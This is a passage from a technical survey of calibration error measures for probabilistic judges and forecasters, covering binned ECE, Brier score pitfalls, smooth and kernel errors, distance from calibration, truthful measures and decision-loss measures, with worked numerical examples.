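*V-ECE* tests the method on 176 yes-or-no classifiers for tabular data. It fits a calibration curve to each classifier's real results and draws new outcomes from that curve, so the true errors are known. The default map combines temperature scaling with boosted decision trees, which add many small corrections. With this map, the method's accuracy in estimating the ordinary calibration error was statistically indistinguishable from that of ECE with 15 equal-mass bins, and better than that of 11 of the 15 other estimators. The estimators differed more in how often they overestimated the error. Versions of the new method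 did so in 13% to 34% of the simulated datasets, compared with 69% to 98% for most estimators that fit and test on the same data. The median estimate was 84% of the true ordinary error but 37% of the true squared error.

The main benefit for yes-or-no claims is thus a cautious estimate rather than a more accurate one. The estimate can support a finding that a judge is miscalibrated by at least a certain amount, allowing for sampling error. A low value cannot show that a judge is calibrated, because the map may have missed the miscalibration. The method can also report overconfidence and underconfidence separately. Estimators that fit and test on the same data did better at ranking eight classifiers by their ordinary calibration error.

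### Low scores from miscalibrated judges

A low Brier score is not evidence of good calibration, because high resolution can outweigh a large calibration error. Suppose half of all claims are true. One judge sorts them into two equal groups, one with 5% true claims and the other with 95%, but states probabilities of 0.15 and 0.85. Its Brier score is 0.0575. A second judge sorts them into two equal groups with 30% and 70% true claims and states probabilities of 0.30 and 0.70. It is perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score is worse, at 0.21.

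Forecasters with equal Brier scores can have different problems. Hoessly simulated 1,000 claims with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. One forecaster stated probabilities 0.1 too high, and another was 0.1 too high or too low at random. Both had a median Brier score of 0.176, compared with 0.166 for forecasts that matched the true probabilities. The first forecaster is miscalibrated, and subtracting 0.1 from its forecasts would fix almost all of the problem. The second is nearly calibrated, because its errors average out at each stated probability, but it has lost resolution, which no recalibration can restore.

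The Brier score also depends on which claims are scored, so scores from different sets of questions are not comparable. In the study by Xi and colleagues, the probe's lowest Brier score for Qwen3-14B was 0.076, on a set where the model answered only 6.6% of the questions correctly. A constant forecast of 6.6% would have scored 0.061.

Chidambaram and Ge point out a related problem when a model chooses among many answers and the evaluator scores only its confidence in its first choice. A model that always picks a wrong class out of 1,000, with a confidence of 0.002, gets a nearly perfect Brier score of 0.000004 for predicting whether its choice is right. Its Brier score over all 1,000 classes would be close to 1. They therefore recommend computing the score from the full set of probabilities.

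Training on a proper score does not guarantee calibration either. The true probabilities have the best expected score, but a model may be unable to express them. Suppose a model can only multiply a feature x by a constant w. In half of the cases x is 0.5 and 50% of claims are true, and in the other half x is 1 and 60% are true. The constant with the best Brier score is 0.68, so the model outputs 0.34 and 0.68, which are too low by 0.16 and too high by 0.08. Overfitting can also cause miscalibration, since a model that has memorized its training examples can be nearly certain about them and then be too certain about new cases.

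*When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) shows which models avoid the problem. If no slowly varying adjustment of a model's predictions can lower its expected loss much, its smooth calibration error must be small. Conversely, if a model is nearly calibrated, such an adjustment can lower its expected loss only slightly. In the example with x, changing 0.34 to 0.5 and 0.68 to 0.6 would lower the Brier score by 0.016, which reveals the miscalibration. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) extends the result to questions with more than two possible answers. Błasiok and colleagues think it plausible that well-trained deep networks meet the condition, which would explain why some are calibrated without separate recalibration.

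## Smooth and kernel measures of distance from calibration

*A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok and colleagues) studies how far a predictor is from the nearest perfectly calibrated one. It shows that two existing measures, the smooth calibration error and the Laplace-kernel error, are related to this distance, and it proposes a third, the interval calibration error. These measures stay small when a tiny change would make the predictions calibrated. An auditor can estimate them without assuming anything about the shape of the judge's error.

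### Defining the distance

For a judge with predictions p, the distance from calibration is

Distance = min E|p − g|

where g ranges over all perfectly calibrated predictions for the same claims. Every such g comes from sorting the claims into groups and stating the actual share of true claims in each group. For the false claim at 0.499 and the true one at 0.501, the true calibration error is 0.499. The distance is only 0.001, because stating 0.5 for both would be calibrated.

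Błasiok and colleagues require a calibration measure to be small whenever the distance from calibration is small, and large whenever that distance is large. Both requirements allow for constant factors and powers, so a measure that behaved like the square root of the distance would meet both.

The true calibration error meets the second demand. Replacing each stated probability with its actual frequency makes a judge calibrated and moves the predictions by exactly the true calibration error, so the distance from calibration is at most that error. But it fails the first demand, as the pair at 0.499 and 0.501 shows. Binned ECE fails the second because errors can cancel inside a bin. The Brier score and log loss fail the first because even a perfectly calibrated judge can score badly on them.

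### Why the data fix the distance only up to a square

Calibration measures normally use only the stated probabilities and the outcomes. The distance from calibration also depends on which claims a better judge could tell apart, and we can't learn that from these data.

Suppose a judge gives 0.4 to half of all claims and 0.6 to the other half. Of the claims at 0.4, 60% are true, and of those at 0.6, 40% are true. Here are two possible explanations, adapted from a proof by Błasiok and colleagues:

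- A fifth of the claims at 0.4 are certain to be true, a fifth of those at 0.6 are certain to be false, and all the others are toss-ups. Moving the certain truths up to 0.6 and the certain falsehoods down to 0.4 makes the judge calibrated. This changes 20% of the predictions by 0.2, so the distance is 0.04.
- Every claim at 0.4 has a 60% chance of being true, and every claim at 0.6 has a 40% chance. The nearest calibrated judge then states 0.5 for everything, and the distance is 0.1.

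A measure computed only from predictions and outcomes must give the same value in both cases. If the judge states 0.49 and 0.51 instead, with actual frequencies of 51% and 49%, the two distances are 0.0004 and 0.01. In general they are 4a² and a, where a is the distance of each prediction from 0.5. Since no such measure can tell these two distances apart, it can determine the distance only up to a square at best.

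Błasiok and colleagues prove that the gap is never much worse than this: the largest distance compatible with the data is at most four times the square root of the smallest. *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2026) shows that even the largest compatible distance is hard to estimate, because no method can do better than a quadratic approximation unless the number of claims grows with the number of different probabilities the judge uses.

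### Smooth calibration error

The smooth calibration error comes from a search for the test function w that best exposes the judge's errors:

Smooth error = max (1/n) Σᵢ w(pᵢ)(yᵢ − pᵢ)

The function w must stay between −1 and 1, and its values at two predictions may differ by no more than the predictions do, a condition called 1-Lipschitz. A good w is positive where the judge's probabilities are too low and negative where they are too high. Without the limit on how fast w changes, it could switch freely between +1 and −1, and the maximum over the whole population would be the true calibration error. With the limit, w must take almost the same value at 0.499 as at 0.501, so the two errors nearly cancel.

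Kakade and Foster introduced the measure in 2008, under the name "weak calibration", to study forecasters who don't randomize. Błasiok and colleagues gave the first efficient way to compute it, a linear program:

1. Create one variable zᵢ for each claim, standing for w(pᵢ).
2. Require every zᵢ to lie between −1 and 1.
3. Sort the claims by prediction, and require the variables of neighboring claims to differ by no more than their predictions do.
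4. Maximize the average of zᵢ(yᵢ − pᵢ).

Standard software can solve this, though it takes longer than binning. For the ten graded answers, the smooth error is 0.050, compared with an ECE of 0.195 in five equal-width bins. The best test function is negative throughout, because the judge's probabilities are slightly too high on average. It ranges from −0.47 at answer C to −1 at answer H, the confident mistake.

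The number of claims needed to estimate the smooth error to within ε grows as 1/ε², whatever the judge's error curve looks like. No estimator of the true calibration error can achieve this rate for every error curve. Those estimators fail on a population whose outcomes flip unpredictably between neighboring predictions, but w changes too slowly to match the flips, so they add little to the smooth error.

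Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, describe the smooth error in another way, by comparing the real outcomes with artificial ones drawn with the judge's stated probabilities. They measure the smallest average change needed to turn the real pairs of prediction and outcome into the artificial pairs, where moving a prediction counts as the size of the move and flipping an outcome counts as 1. In the long run, the smooth error is between half this average change and the full amount.

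The smooth error is also between half and twice the smallest distance compatible with the data, but the square relation still leaves the actual distance very uncertain. With a smooth error of 0.01, the proven upper limit on the actual distance is 4 × √0.02, or about 0.57.

### The smooth error of a judge with two values

For a judge that uses only two probabilities, a and b, with a < b, the linear program is simple to solve. Let A = (the share of claims given probability a) × (the fraction of them that are true − a), and define B the same way for b. The program maximizes z₁A + z₂B, where z₁ and z₂ lie between −1 and 1 and differ by at most b − a.

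If A and B have the same sign, both variables can take the same extreme value, and the smooth error equals the true calibration error, |A| + |B|. The judge that states 0.3 and 0.8 and is too high at both has A = −0.04 and B = −0.09, so its smooth error is 0.13.

If the signs differ, the best choice puts the variable with the larger error at an extreme and moves the other as far from it as allowed. The result is

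Smooth error = (larger − smaller) + (b − a) × smaller

where "larger" and "smaller" refer to the absolute values of A and B. The judge that states 0.62 and 0.78, with errors of 15 points in opposite directions, has A = 0.075 and B = −0.075. Its smooth error is 0.16 × 0.075 = 0.012, less than a tenth of its true calibration error of 0.15.

### Laplace-kernel calibration error

Another approach compares the residuals yᵢ − pᵢ of every pair of claims and gives more weight to pairs with similar predictions:

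Kernel error = √[ (1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ (yᵢ − pᵢ)(yⱼ − pⱼ) K(pᵢ, pⱼ) ]

The weight K is called a kernel, and the Laplace kernel is e^(−|pᵢ − pⱼ|). It equals 1 for equal predictions and falls to 0.37 for predictions of 0 and 1. If a judge's predictions for two claims are similar and both too low, the product of their residuals is positive and raises the error. Residuals of opposite sign lower it. Aviral Kumar, Sarawagi and Jain proposed kernel errors in 2018 as a penalty for training neural networks, because ECE is hard to use this way.

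The exact sum has n² terms, which is 100 million for 10,000 claims. Błasiok and colleagues suggest averaging 10n randomly chosen terms instead, or 100,000 here, and taking the square root. They also describe a faster method that resembles binning. It draws a random bin width and offset, adds up the signed residuals in each bin, sums the squares of these totals, and divides by n². If the width comes from a suitable distribution, two predictions share a bin with probability e^(−|pᵢ − pⱼ|), so the average result over many draws is exactly the squared Laplace error.

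Noise affects the Laplace error less than it affects ECE. For a perfectly calibrated judge whose predictions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the expected squared Laplace error over n claims is 1/(6n), because on average only the terms that pair a claim with itself contribute. The expected squared binned error with B bins is B times as large, so the Laplace error has only as much noise as a single bin. For 200 claims, the square root of 1/(6n) is 0.03. The Laplace error for the ten graded answers is 0.058.

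A kernel error is also found by searching over test functions of limited size, and the kernel determines how size is measured. For the Laplace kernel, the measure combines the function's squared values and squared slope, which makes the search similar to the one for the smooth error. The Gaussian kernel, e^(−(pᵢ − pⱼ)²), also limits all higher derivatives, which rules out rapidly oscillating functions unless their amplitude is extremely small.

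Błasiok and colleagues use this to construct judges whose miscalibration the Gaussian kernel almost completely misses. Each judge's scores alternate between too high and too low in waves whose length is proportional to a small number ε. As ε shrinks, the smooth error falls no faster than ε^(5/2), while the Gaussian error falls at least as fast as e^(−1/ε). Halving ε from 0.1 to 0.05 divides the first expression by about 6 and the second by about 22,000. The Gaussian error therefore fails the second demand, although few real judges are likely to have errors like these.

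### Kernel tests and many classes

Widmann, Lindsten and Zachariah (2019), in *Calibration Tests in Multi-Class Classification*, turned kernel errors into statistical tests. One of their estimators leaves out pairs that match a claim with itself. For a calibrated judge, the remaining products average zero, so a value well above zero is evidence of miscalibration. With the Laplace kernel, this estimate of the squared error for the ten graded answers is −0.018, which gives no sign of miscalibration.

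The approach is most useful when a model chooses among many classes and an auditor wants to check all its probabilities. Bins are impractical in that case because the number of cells multiplies with each added class and most cells stay empty. A kernel needs only a measure of how similar two lists of probabilities are. The residual is also a list, with one entry per class. The tests also give p-values, which are easier to interpret than a kernel error with no familiar scale.

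### Interval calibration error

Interval calibration error keeps the bins but charges for their width:

Interval error = min over all sets of bins of (binned ECE + average bin width)

The average weights each bin by its share of the predictions. Errors can cancel within a wide bin, but wider bins add a larger penalty, so a judge can't get a low value merely through this cancellation.

For any set of bins, the binned ECE plus the average bin width is at least the distance from calibration, where the average is taken over predictions. Replacing every prediction with the actual frequency in its bin makes the judge calibrated, so the distance is at most the average change this requires. Moving a prediction to its bin's mean prediction changes it by at most the bin's width, which averages to at most the average width. Moving it from there to the actual frequency changes it by the difference between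 the two, which averages to the binned ECE.

Searching over all possible bins would be slow, so Błasiok and colleagues instead try bin widths of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on. For each width they shift all the edges together by random amounts, average the resulting ECEs and add the width. The smallest total is the estimate. This estimate satisfies nearly the same bounds as the full measure, but the number of claims their guarantee requires grows as 1/ε³, faster than for the smooth error.

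The random shifts prevent large jumps. With bins of width 0.1, an edge falls between 0.499 and 0.501 in 2% of shifts, so the average ECE for that pair is about 0.01, while fixed bins give either 0 or 0.499. The full interval error can still jump, but not when the distance from calibration is close to zero.

Błasiok and colleagues recommend that evaluators who must keep ordinary bins shift all the bin edges together by a random amount, then add the average bin width to the measured ECE. With 20 equal-width bins, an ECE of 0.03 then means the distance from calibration is at most 0.08, apart from sampling error. Because the bin width is added, no judge can score below 0.05 with 20 bins or 0.10 with ten. Using more bins lowers this minimum but adds noise.

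### SmoothECE

Błasiok and Nakkiran (2024), in *Smooth ECE*, suspect that binned ECE remains popular partly because people can read it off a reliability diagram. They designed a measure that has its own matching diagram and also meets both demands. For a smoothing width σ, called the bandwidth, it is

SmoothECE at σ = ∫ | (1/n) Σᵢ K(t, pᵢ)(yᵢ − pᵢ) | dt

K is a bell curve of width σ centered on pᵢ. It spreads each residual over nearby probabilities, and any part that would fall below 0 or above 1 is reflected back inside. The formula sums the spread-out residuals at each probability t, takes the absolute value, and integrates over t from 0 to 1. Residuals of opposite sign cancel if their predictions are close relative to σ.

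A wider bell curve allows more cancellation, so the result never increases as σ grows. Exactly one σ therefore equals the result it produces, and a computer can find it by repeatedly halving an interval. Błasiok and Nakkiran define SmoothECE as this value, so the user doesn't have to choose a bandwidth. Larger measured errors lead to heavier smoothing.

This rule connects the measure to the distance from calibration. At any bandwidth σ, the smoothed error plus σ is an upper bound, up to a constant factor, on the smallest distance compatible with the data, much as interval error gives an upper bound by adding the bin width. With a large fixed σ, the measure could miss errors that alternate quickly, while with a tiny σ it would behave like the true calibration error. At the chosen σ, SmoothECE is at least half the smallest compatible distance and at most twice its square root.

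Computing SmoothECE takes little more than linear time, and the free Python package relplot does it with error bars. In the paper's opening example, ECE with 15 bins is 0.161 and SmoothECE is 0.138 ± 0.016. Błasiok and Nakkiran acknowledge that other tools may suit special cases better. For example, they consider it very reasonable to give each value its own bin if a forecaster uses only a few values, such as multiples of 10%.

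### Comparing the measures

The table gives long-run values, without sampling noise, for three judges from earlier sections. The "largest distance" is the largest distance from calibration compatible with the predictions and outcomes.

| Stated probabilities | True calibration error | Largest distance | Smooth | Laplace | Interval | SmoothECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 and 0.8, both too high | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
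| 0.62 too low, 0.78 too high | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.012 | 0.041 | 0.15 | 0.092 |
| 0.499 and 0.501 | 0.499 | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.016 | 0.002 | 0.020 |

All four measures meet both requirements, but they can differ by a factor of ten or more when a judge's errors have opposite signs. The choice of measure hardly matters if the judge errs in the same direction everywhere.

Błasiok and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulated data. They started with a perfectly calibrated judge whose predictions were spread evenly between 0 and 1. They used temperature scaling to push the predictions toward 0 and 1, which made the judge overconfident, or toward 0.5, which made it underconfident. They simulated each setting 50 times with 10,000 claims, and in a second run with 1,000. The results varied little between repetitions, even with 1,000 claims.

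For overconfident judges, all the measures rose and fell together. For moderately underconfident ones, interval error and 20-bin ECE were much higher than the smooth and Laplace errors, which stayed close to each other throughout. As underconfidence became extreme, all the predictions moved close to 0.5, and the distance from calibration approached zero. The smooth, Laplace and interval errors did too, but the binned ECE did not. With 20 bins, 0.5 is a bin edge. Claims just below it are true 25% of the time on average and claims just above it 75% of the time, so the ECE approaches 0.25.

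The simulation cannot show which measure was closest to the actual distance at moderate temperatures, because the predictions and outcomes do not determine it.

### What these measures give up

An ECE of 0.05 means an average gap of five percentage points. A Laplace error of 0.05 has no such simple interpretation, and it is not comparable with a smooth error or SmoothECE of 0.05. Auditors can compare two judges using the same measure, but there is no established threshold for an acceptable value.

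The measures may also be too lenient for some users. The extremely underconfident judge in the simulation counts as almost calibrated, because rounding its predictions to 0.5 would make it calibrated. But someone who reads its 0.501 as a toss-up is badly misinformed, since such claims are true 75% of the time on average. Gopalan and colleagues show that people who act on predictions with a tiny smooth error can still suffer large losses, unless they first add some random noise to the predictions.

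Distance from calibration also gives little weight to small absolute errors, even where they matter a great deal. A judge that states 0.01 for events that happen once in 10,000 cases overstates the risk a hundredfold, but its distance from calibration is only 0.0099. Binned ECE has the same weakness. Błasiok and Nakkiran extend SmoothECE to other ways of measuring the gap between two probabilities, including the difference in their logits, which gives more weight to errors near 0 and 1.

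Sampling noise still raises the estimated errors. For the perfectly calibrated judge with evenly spread predictions and 200 claims, a constant test function alone gives an average smooth error of 0.023.

None of these measures penalizes uninformative predictions. In the long run, a judge that always states the base rate scores zero on all of them, as it does on ECE, so an auditor also needs a score that reflects resolution.

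## Calibration measures that reward honest reports or good decisions

A calibration measure is truthful if a judge that knows the true probabilities gets the lowest expected error by stating them. Let q₁, …, qₙ be the true probabilities of n claims, and let each outcome yᵢ be 1 with probability qᵢ. A measure M is truthful if, for every list p of stated probabilities,

E[M(q, y)] ≤ E[M(p, y)]

Binned ECE, smooth calibration error and distance from calibration all fail this test, because replacing every prediction with the average never raises them. This does little harm when an auditor computes the measure once, on a judge that nobody tuned to lower it, but it matters when a developer uses the measure to train a judge or pick the best of fifty, because the process then favors any distortion that lowers the measure.

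Truthfulness alone is easy to achieve. The Brier score is truthful, and so is a measure that gives every judge zero. A calibration measure should also be complete, meaning that a calibrated judge's expected error goes to zero as the data grow, and sound, meaning that a miscalibrated judge's expected error does not. The Brier score is not complete, since a calibrated judge that always states 0.5 scores 0.25 on any amount of data.

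### Forecasting one event at a time

*Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) introduced the truthfulness requirement for forecasters who learn each outcome before making the next forecast. One of its examples uses events in blocks of three. The first event is a fair coin flip, the second never happens and the third always does. An honest forecaster states probabilities of 1/2, 0 and 1. Over 900 events, the 300 coin flips typically produce about 7 more or fewer heads than the expected 150, and this chance imbalance counts as calibration error.

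A strategic forecaster can remove the imbalance. It also states 1/2 for the coin flip. If the coin lands heads, it states 1/2 again for the event that cannot happen, and if the coin lands tails, it states 1/2 for the event that must happen. Half of the events with a forecast of 1/2 then occur, so the calibration error is zero even though the forecaster misstated one probability in every block. The Brier score penalizes these misstatements, doubling from 0.083 to 0.167.

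Forecasters can also improve their scores by misreporting when every event is uncertain. Qiao and Zheng showed that honest forecasts of T independent, identical events can have a total distance from calibration of order √T, while a strategic forecaster can keep the total to a power of log T. Haghtalab and colleagues prove a gap of the same size for smooth error, for any independent events whose probabilities stay away from 0 and 1. A total of √T averages to 1/√T per forecast, or about 0.01 for 10,000 forecasts. Gaming these measures therefore improves a score by no more than the usual sampling noise, but that can decide a close comparison.

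Their remedy is the subsampled smooth calibration error. It includes each forecast with probability 1/2, computes the total smooth error of the included forecasts, and averages over all possible selections. A forecaster can balance the whole record but not every random half of it. In the example with 900 events, the honest and the strategic forecaster both have an expected error of about 4.9, so the strategic one gains nothing. Haghtalab and colleagues prove that an honest forecaster's expected error is at most a constant multiple of the lowest possible one. The drawback is that even a perfectly calibrated record no longer scores zero, because a random half of it is usually unbalanced.

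Gokul, Hartline and colleagues prove in *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (2026) that a complete and sound measure cannot be exactly truthful when forecasts are sequential, even if the events are independent. Suppose a forecaster predicts whether each of ten fair coins will land heads, then predicts ten events that are certain to happen. All ten coins land tails once in 1,024 cases. An honest forecaster's record then has ten forecasts of 1/2 for heads that didn't happen, followed by ten correct forecasts of 1. If the forecaster keeps stating 1/2 instead, the record is perfectly balanced, because half of the twenty events happened. A forecaster who does this only when all ten coins land tails, and is otherwise honest, gets a lower expected error than one who is always honest. The example assumes that the measure ignores the order of the forecasts, but the general proof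 does not.

The possible gain from lying can be tiny, however. Gokul and colleagues subtract a threshold from the smooth error, count negative results as zero, and add a small multiple of the Brier score. An honest forecaster's smooth error almost always falls below the threshold, so the forecaster has little to gain by lying. The relative gain shrinks almost exponentially as the number of forecasts, T, grows. The threshold is a serious drawback for an audit, though. Their theorem allows a threshold of T^(−1/4), for example, which would ignore any smooth error below 0.10 in a set of 10,000 forecasts.

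### Averaged two-bin error

Exact truthfulness is possible when the judge states all its probabilities before seeing any outcomes, as in most audits of AI judges. Hartline and colleagues achieve it with the averaged two-bin error:

1. Pick a cut-off t at random between 0 and 1.
2. Add up the residuals yᵢ − pᵢ of all claims with predictions below t, and separately those of all other claims.
3. Square the two totals, add the squares and divide by n².
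4. Average the result over all cut-offs.

As a formula,

Two-bin error = (1/n²) ∫₀¹ [ (Σ_{pᵢ<t} (yᵢ − pᵢ))² + (Σ_{pᵢ≥t} (yᵢ − pᵢ))² ] dt

The average can be computed exactly without simulation, because the totals change only when t passes a prediction. Suppose a judge states 0.25 and 0.75 for two claims and both are false. The residuals are −0.25 and −0.75. Half of all cut-offs separate the claims, and for these the squared totals sum to 0.0625 + 0.5625 = 0.625. The other cut-offs leave both claims on one side, where the squared total is 1. The average is therefore 0.8125, and dividing by n² = 4 gives about 0.203.

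The following comparison assumes that the two claims are independent and have true probabilities of 0.25 and 0.75. The honest judge states those probabilities, while the other judge states 0.5 for both claims.

| Outcome | Chance | Honest judge | Always 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both false | 3/16 | 0.203 | 0.250 |
| Both true | 3/16 | 0.203 | 0.250 |
| Only the second true | 9/16 | 0.016 | 0 |
| Only the first true | 1/16 | 0.141 | 0 |
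| Expected error | | 0.094 | 0.094 |

On smooth error, the uninformative judge had the advantage in this example, with 0.188 against 0.234. Here the two judges tie.

### Why honesty is optimal

The proof uses the fact that the variance of a sum of independent quantities is the sum of their variances. Fix a cut-off. The stated probabilities then determine which claims fall on each side, and the outcomes have no influence on this. On either side, the total residual has mean Σ(qᵢ − pᵢ) and variance Σqᵢ(1 − qᵢ). The expected square of any quantity is its squared mean plus its variance. Adding the two sides gives a variance of Σqᵢ(1 − qᵢ) over all claims, wherever the cut-off lies. After averaging over cut-offs,

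Expected two-bin error = (two-bin error with qᵢ in place of yᵢ) + (1/n²) Σᵢ qᵢ(1 − qᵢ)

The judge cannot change the last term. The first term is never negative, and it is zero when every pᵢ equals qᵢ.

This result is surprising because scores that reward honesty usually improve as forecasts move toward the truth, but calibration does not always improve this way. If rainy and dry days alternate, a constant forecast of 50% is calibrated. Forecasting 75% on rainy days and 25% on dry days is closer to the truth but not calibrated. Hartline and colleagues explain that the conflict disappears if the measure has to reward honest reports only when the claims are independent.

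The guarantee can fail when claims are correlated. Suppose two claims each have a 50% chance of being true and always turn out the same way. A judge that honestly states 0.5 for both gets a two-bin error of 0.25, while one that states 0.4 and 0.6 gets 0.226. Many forecasting questions are correlated, such as those about several races in one election, so an auditor can't assume the measure is truthful for them.

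### Reading the number

For the ten graded answers, the two-bin error is 0.0036. Cut-offs between 0.55 and 0.65 contribute over two fifths of it, because the judge's probabilities are too low overall below that range and too high overall above it. If the judge were perfectly calibrated, the expected error would be Σpᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/100 = 0.015, so the result gives no sign of miscalibration. This expected error is useful for interpreting a result, but if an evaluator subtracted it from the score, the measure would no longer reward honest reports, because a judge could increase the deduction by stating probabilities closer to 0.5.

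The two-bin error is on a squared scale. It is at least 2/9 of the squared smooth error and at most six times the smooth error. A variant that uses absolute totals and divides by n is at least 2/3 of the smooth error and at most six times the smooth error, but it is not truthful. For the ten answers, the variant is 0.068 and the smooth error is 0.050.

Two bins are enough because the cut-off between them is chosen at random. For the judge that uses only 0.62 and 0.78, the errors cancel when both groups of claims fall on the same side of the cut-off. But 16% of cut-offs separate the groups, so the two-bin error is 0.0018 in the long run. More generally, any slowly varying test function is a weighted combination of step functions, and the random cut-off can fall at any of their steps.

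The calculation is also fast. It sorts the n predictions and passes through them once, which takes time proportional to n log n. An approximation accurate enough for a calibration test takes time proportional to n. The best earlier method for approximating the smooth error took time proportional to n log² n.

### Making binned error truthful

Ordinary squared binned error is not truthful because it divides each bin's squared total residual by the bin's size. Each occupied bin then adds about the same amount of noise, however few claims it holds. An honest judge whose predictions spread over ten bins has about ten times as much expected noise as a judge that puts all its predictions in one bin.

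Leaving out the division by bin size solves the problem:

(1/n²) Σₖ (Σ_{i in bin k} (yᵢ − pᵢ))²

*Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) shows that the proof for two bins works for any bins that do not depend on the outcomes. Equal-mass bins all have the same size, so the formula differs from the usual squared error only by a constant factor. The only change an evaluator has to make is to split tied predictions at random between bins.

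For the ten graded answers in five equal-mass bins, the usual squared calibration error is 0.101. A judge that always stated 0.6 would get 0 if all its predictions shared a bin. If we split its tied predictions at random into five pairs, it would get 0.107 on average.

The guarantee requires squaring the gaps and setting the number of bins without looking at the outcomes. The sweep of Roelofs and colleagues chooses the number of bins from the outcomes, so the proof does not cover it. Taking a square root at the end also breaks the guarantee. In the example with two claims, the square root of the two-bin error averages 0.263 for the honest judge but 0.188 for the judge that always states 0.5. Soundness also requires the number of bins to grow with the data, and Hartline and colleagues suggest the cube root of n.

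When a question has several possible answers, the same formula is truthful if the evaluator applies it to each answer separately and averages the results. It is not truthful when applied to the model's confidence in its top answer, because the model can change which answer it puts first, and that changes the claim being tested. Lu and colleagues make this version truthful by adding the model's error rate divided by n.

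They also tested whether truthful errors give steadier rankings. They saved many versions of image classifiers during training on CIFAR-100, recalibrated each with temperature scaling, and measured its calibration on 5,000 images with between 5 and 2,000 bins. The more accurate versions had lower truthful errors throughout that range, whereas their ordinary confidence errors could be higher or lower than those of less accurate versions, depending on the number of bins.

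The rankings are stable partly because they reflect how well the models predict, so their stability is limited evidence about calibration. For a nearly calibrated model, the truthful error consists mostly of the noise term, which for the classwise version is proportional to the Brier score. Lu and colleagues also warn that the ranking guarantees may fail for models that are far from calibrated, such as language models after instruction tuning or reinforcement learning.

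### What truthfulness leaves unmeasured

Truthfulness guarantees that no report has a lower expected error than an honest one, but the error of an uninformative report can be almost as low. For claims drawn at random, the expected two-bin error of any calibrated judge is its long-run Brier score divided by n. Honesty is then the only optimal strategy, but stating the base rate instead raises the expected error by only the lost resolution divided by n.

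Suppose 1,000 claims have true probabilities spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. The honest judge has an expected two-bin error of 0.000241, and a judge that always states 0.5 has an expected error of 0.000250. The constant judge's error has a standard deviation of about 0.00035 across samples, so a single audit could easily rank it above the honest judge. More data do not help, because both errors shrink toward zero. On the ten graded answers, the constant forecast of 0.6 has a two-bin error of exactly 0. An auditor therefore has to measure resolution separately, for example with the Brier score.

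### Losses from acting on the probabilities

Another way to judge probabilities is by the payoffs of people who act on them. Someone who trusts a forecast takes the action with the highest expected payoff at the stated probability. U-calibration, which Kleinberg and colleagues introduced in 2023, compares that person's payoff with the payoff from the best constant forecast in hindsight. The U-calibration error is the largest shortfall across all decision problems with bounded payoffs.

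A low U-calibration error does not imply calibration. In *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, Hu and Wu (2024) consider a judge that states 25% for events that never happen and 75% for events that always do. Everyone who trusts it does at least as well as with a constant forecast, so its U-calibration error is zero. Hu and Wu therefore propose the calibration decision loss, which is the payoff lost by using the judge's stated probabilities instead of perfectly recalibrated ones. Like U-calibration error, it is the largest such loss over all decision problems with payoffs between 0 and 1, but it is zero only for a calibrated judge.

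Suppose a forecaster states a 40% chance of rain on half of all days and 60% on the others, while the actual frequencies are 20% and 80%. The true calibration error is 0.2. Someone who takes an umbrella whenever the stated chance of rain is above 50% loses nothing, because recalibration would not change any decision. Another person loses 1 by getting wet and 0.5 by carrying an umbrella needlessly, and so takes one whenever the stated chance is above 1/3. On days with a 40% forecast, this person loses 0.4 on average by taking the umbrella and would lose 0.2 by leaving it at home. Over all days, the loss from miscalibration averages 0.1 per day.

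Hu and Wu prove that the calibration decision loss is at least the square of the true calibration error and at most twice that error. If the true error is 0.05, the worst-off user loses between 0.0025 and 0.10 per decision. Like other calibration measures, the decision loss is zero for a judge that always states the base rate.

### Why a small smooth error does not protect users

Smooth error gives no such guarantee. *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (Hartline, Wu and Yang, 2025) describes a forecaster that states a 50.01% chance of rain on dry days and 49.99% on rainy days, with equally many of each. Like the judge that states 0.499 and 0.501, it has a tiny smooth error, and its distance from calibration is 0.0001. Yet someone who takes an umbrella whenever the forecast exceeds 50% makes the wrong choice every day. The smooth error stays small because smooth measures are designed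 to be insensitive to abrupt changes, such as the switch in this person's decision at 50%.

Adding random noise to the forecasts limits the damage. If the distance from calibration is ε, suitable noise reduces both the true calibration error and the decision loss to the order of √ε, and no method that adjusts each forecast without seeing outcomes can guarantee a better rate. Noise of size w can add an error of about w, and it leaves forecasts that differ by ε distinguishable to a degree of about ε/w. The two effects balance when w is about √ε, or 0.01 in this example. The noisy forecasts then fall above and below 50% about equally often whether or not it rains, so the umbrella carrier is right about half the time, no better than with a constant forecast of 50%. Recalibration on past outcomes would do far more, because it would turn 50.01% into 0 and 49.99% into 1.

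Qiao and Zhao (2025), in *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures*, ask whether a measure can both protect users and reward honesty in sequential forecasting. U-calibration does not do both, partly because it gives forecasters a reason to exaggerate their uncertainty. They prove that no measure can fully do both. If a measure limits the losses of everyone who trusts the forecasts and assigns honest forecasts of T fair coin flips a total error of order √T, then in some situations it assigns an honest forecaster an error of order T and a strategic forecaster an error of only order √T.

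Such situations require probabilities that sit exactly at a decision threshold, which some randomness in the true probabilities can rule out. Qiao and Zhao's measure, subsampled step calibration, adds up the residuals of all forecasts at or below a cut-off, takes the largest absolute total across cut-offs, and averages it over random halves of the record, as subsampled smooth error does. With that randomness, honesty is optimal up to a moderate factor and a small added term. For independent events, it is optimal up to a constant factor even without the randomness.

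Using the worst cut-off, rather than averaging over random ones, matters to users. In the example with forecasts of 50.01% and 49.99%, a cut-off of 50% gives an error of 0.25 per forecast before subsampling. The averaged two-bin error is only 0.000025, because very few random cut-offs fall between the two forecasts.

### Matching the score to the decision

The calibration decision loss describes the worst-off user, but an auditor often wants to know which of two judges is better for typical users. *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification* (Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues, 2026) calls a score decision-aligned if it ranks judges in the same order as their average payoff under some fixed weighting of the possible decisions.

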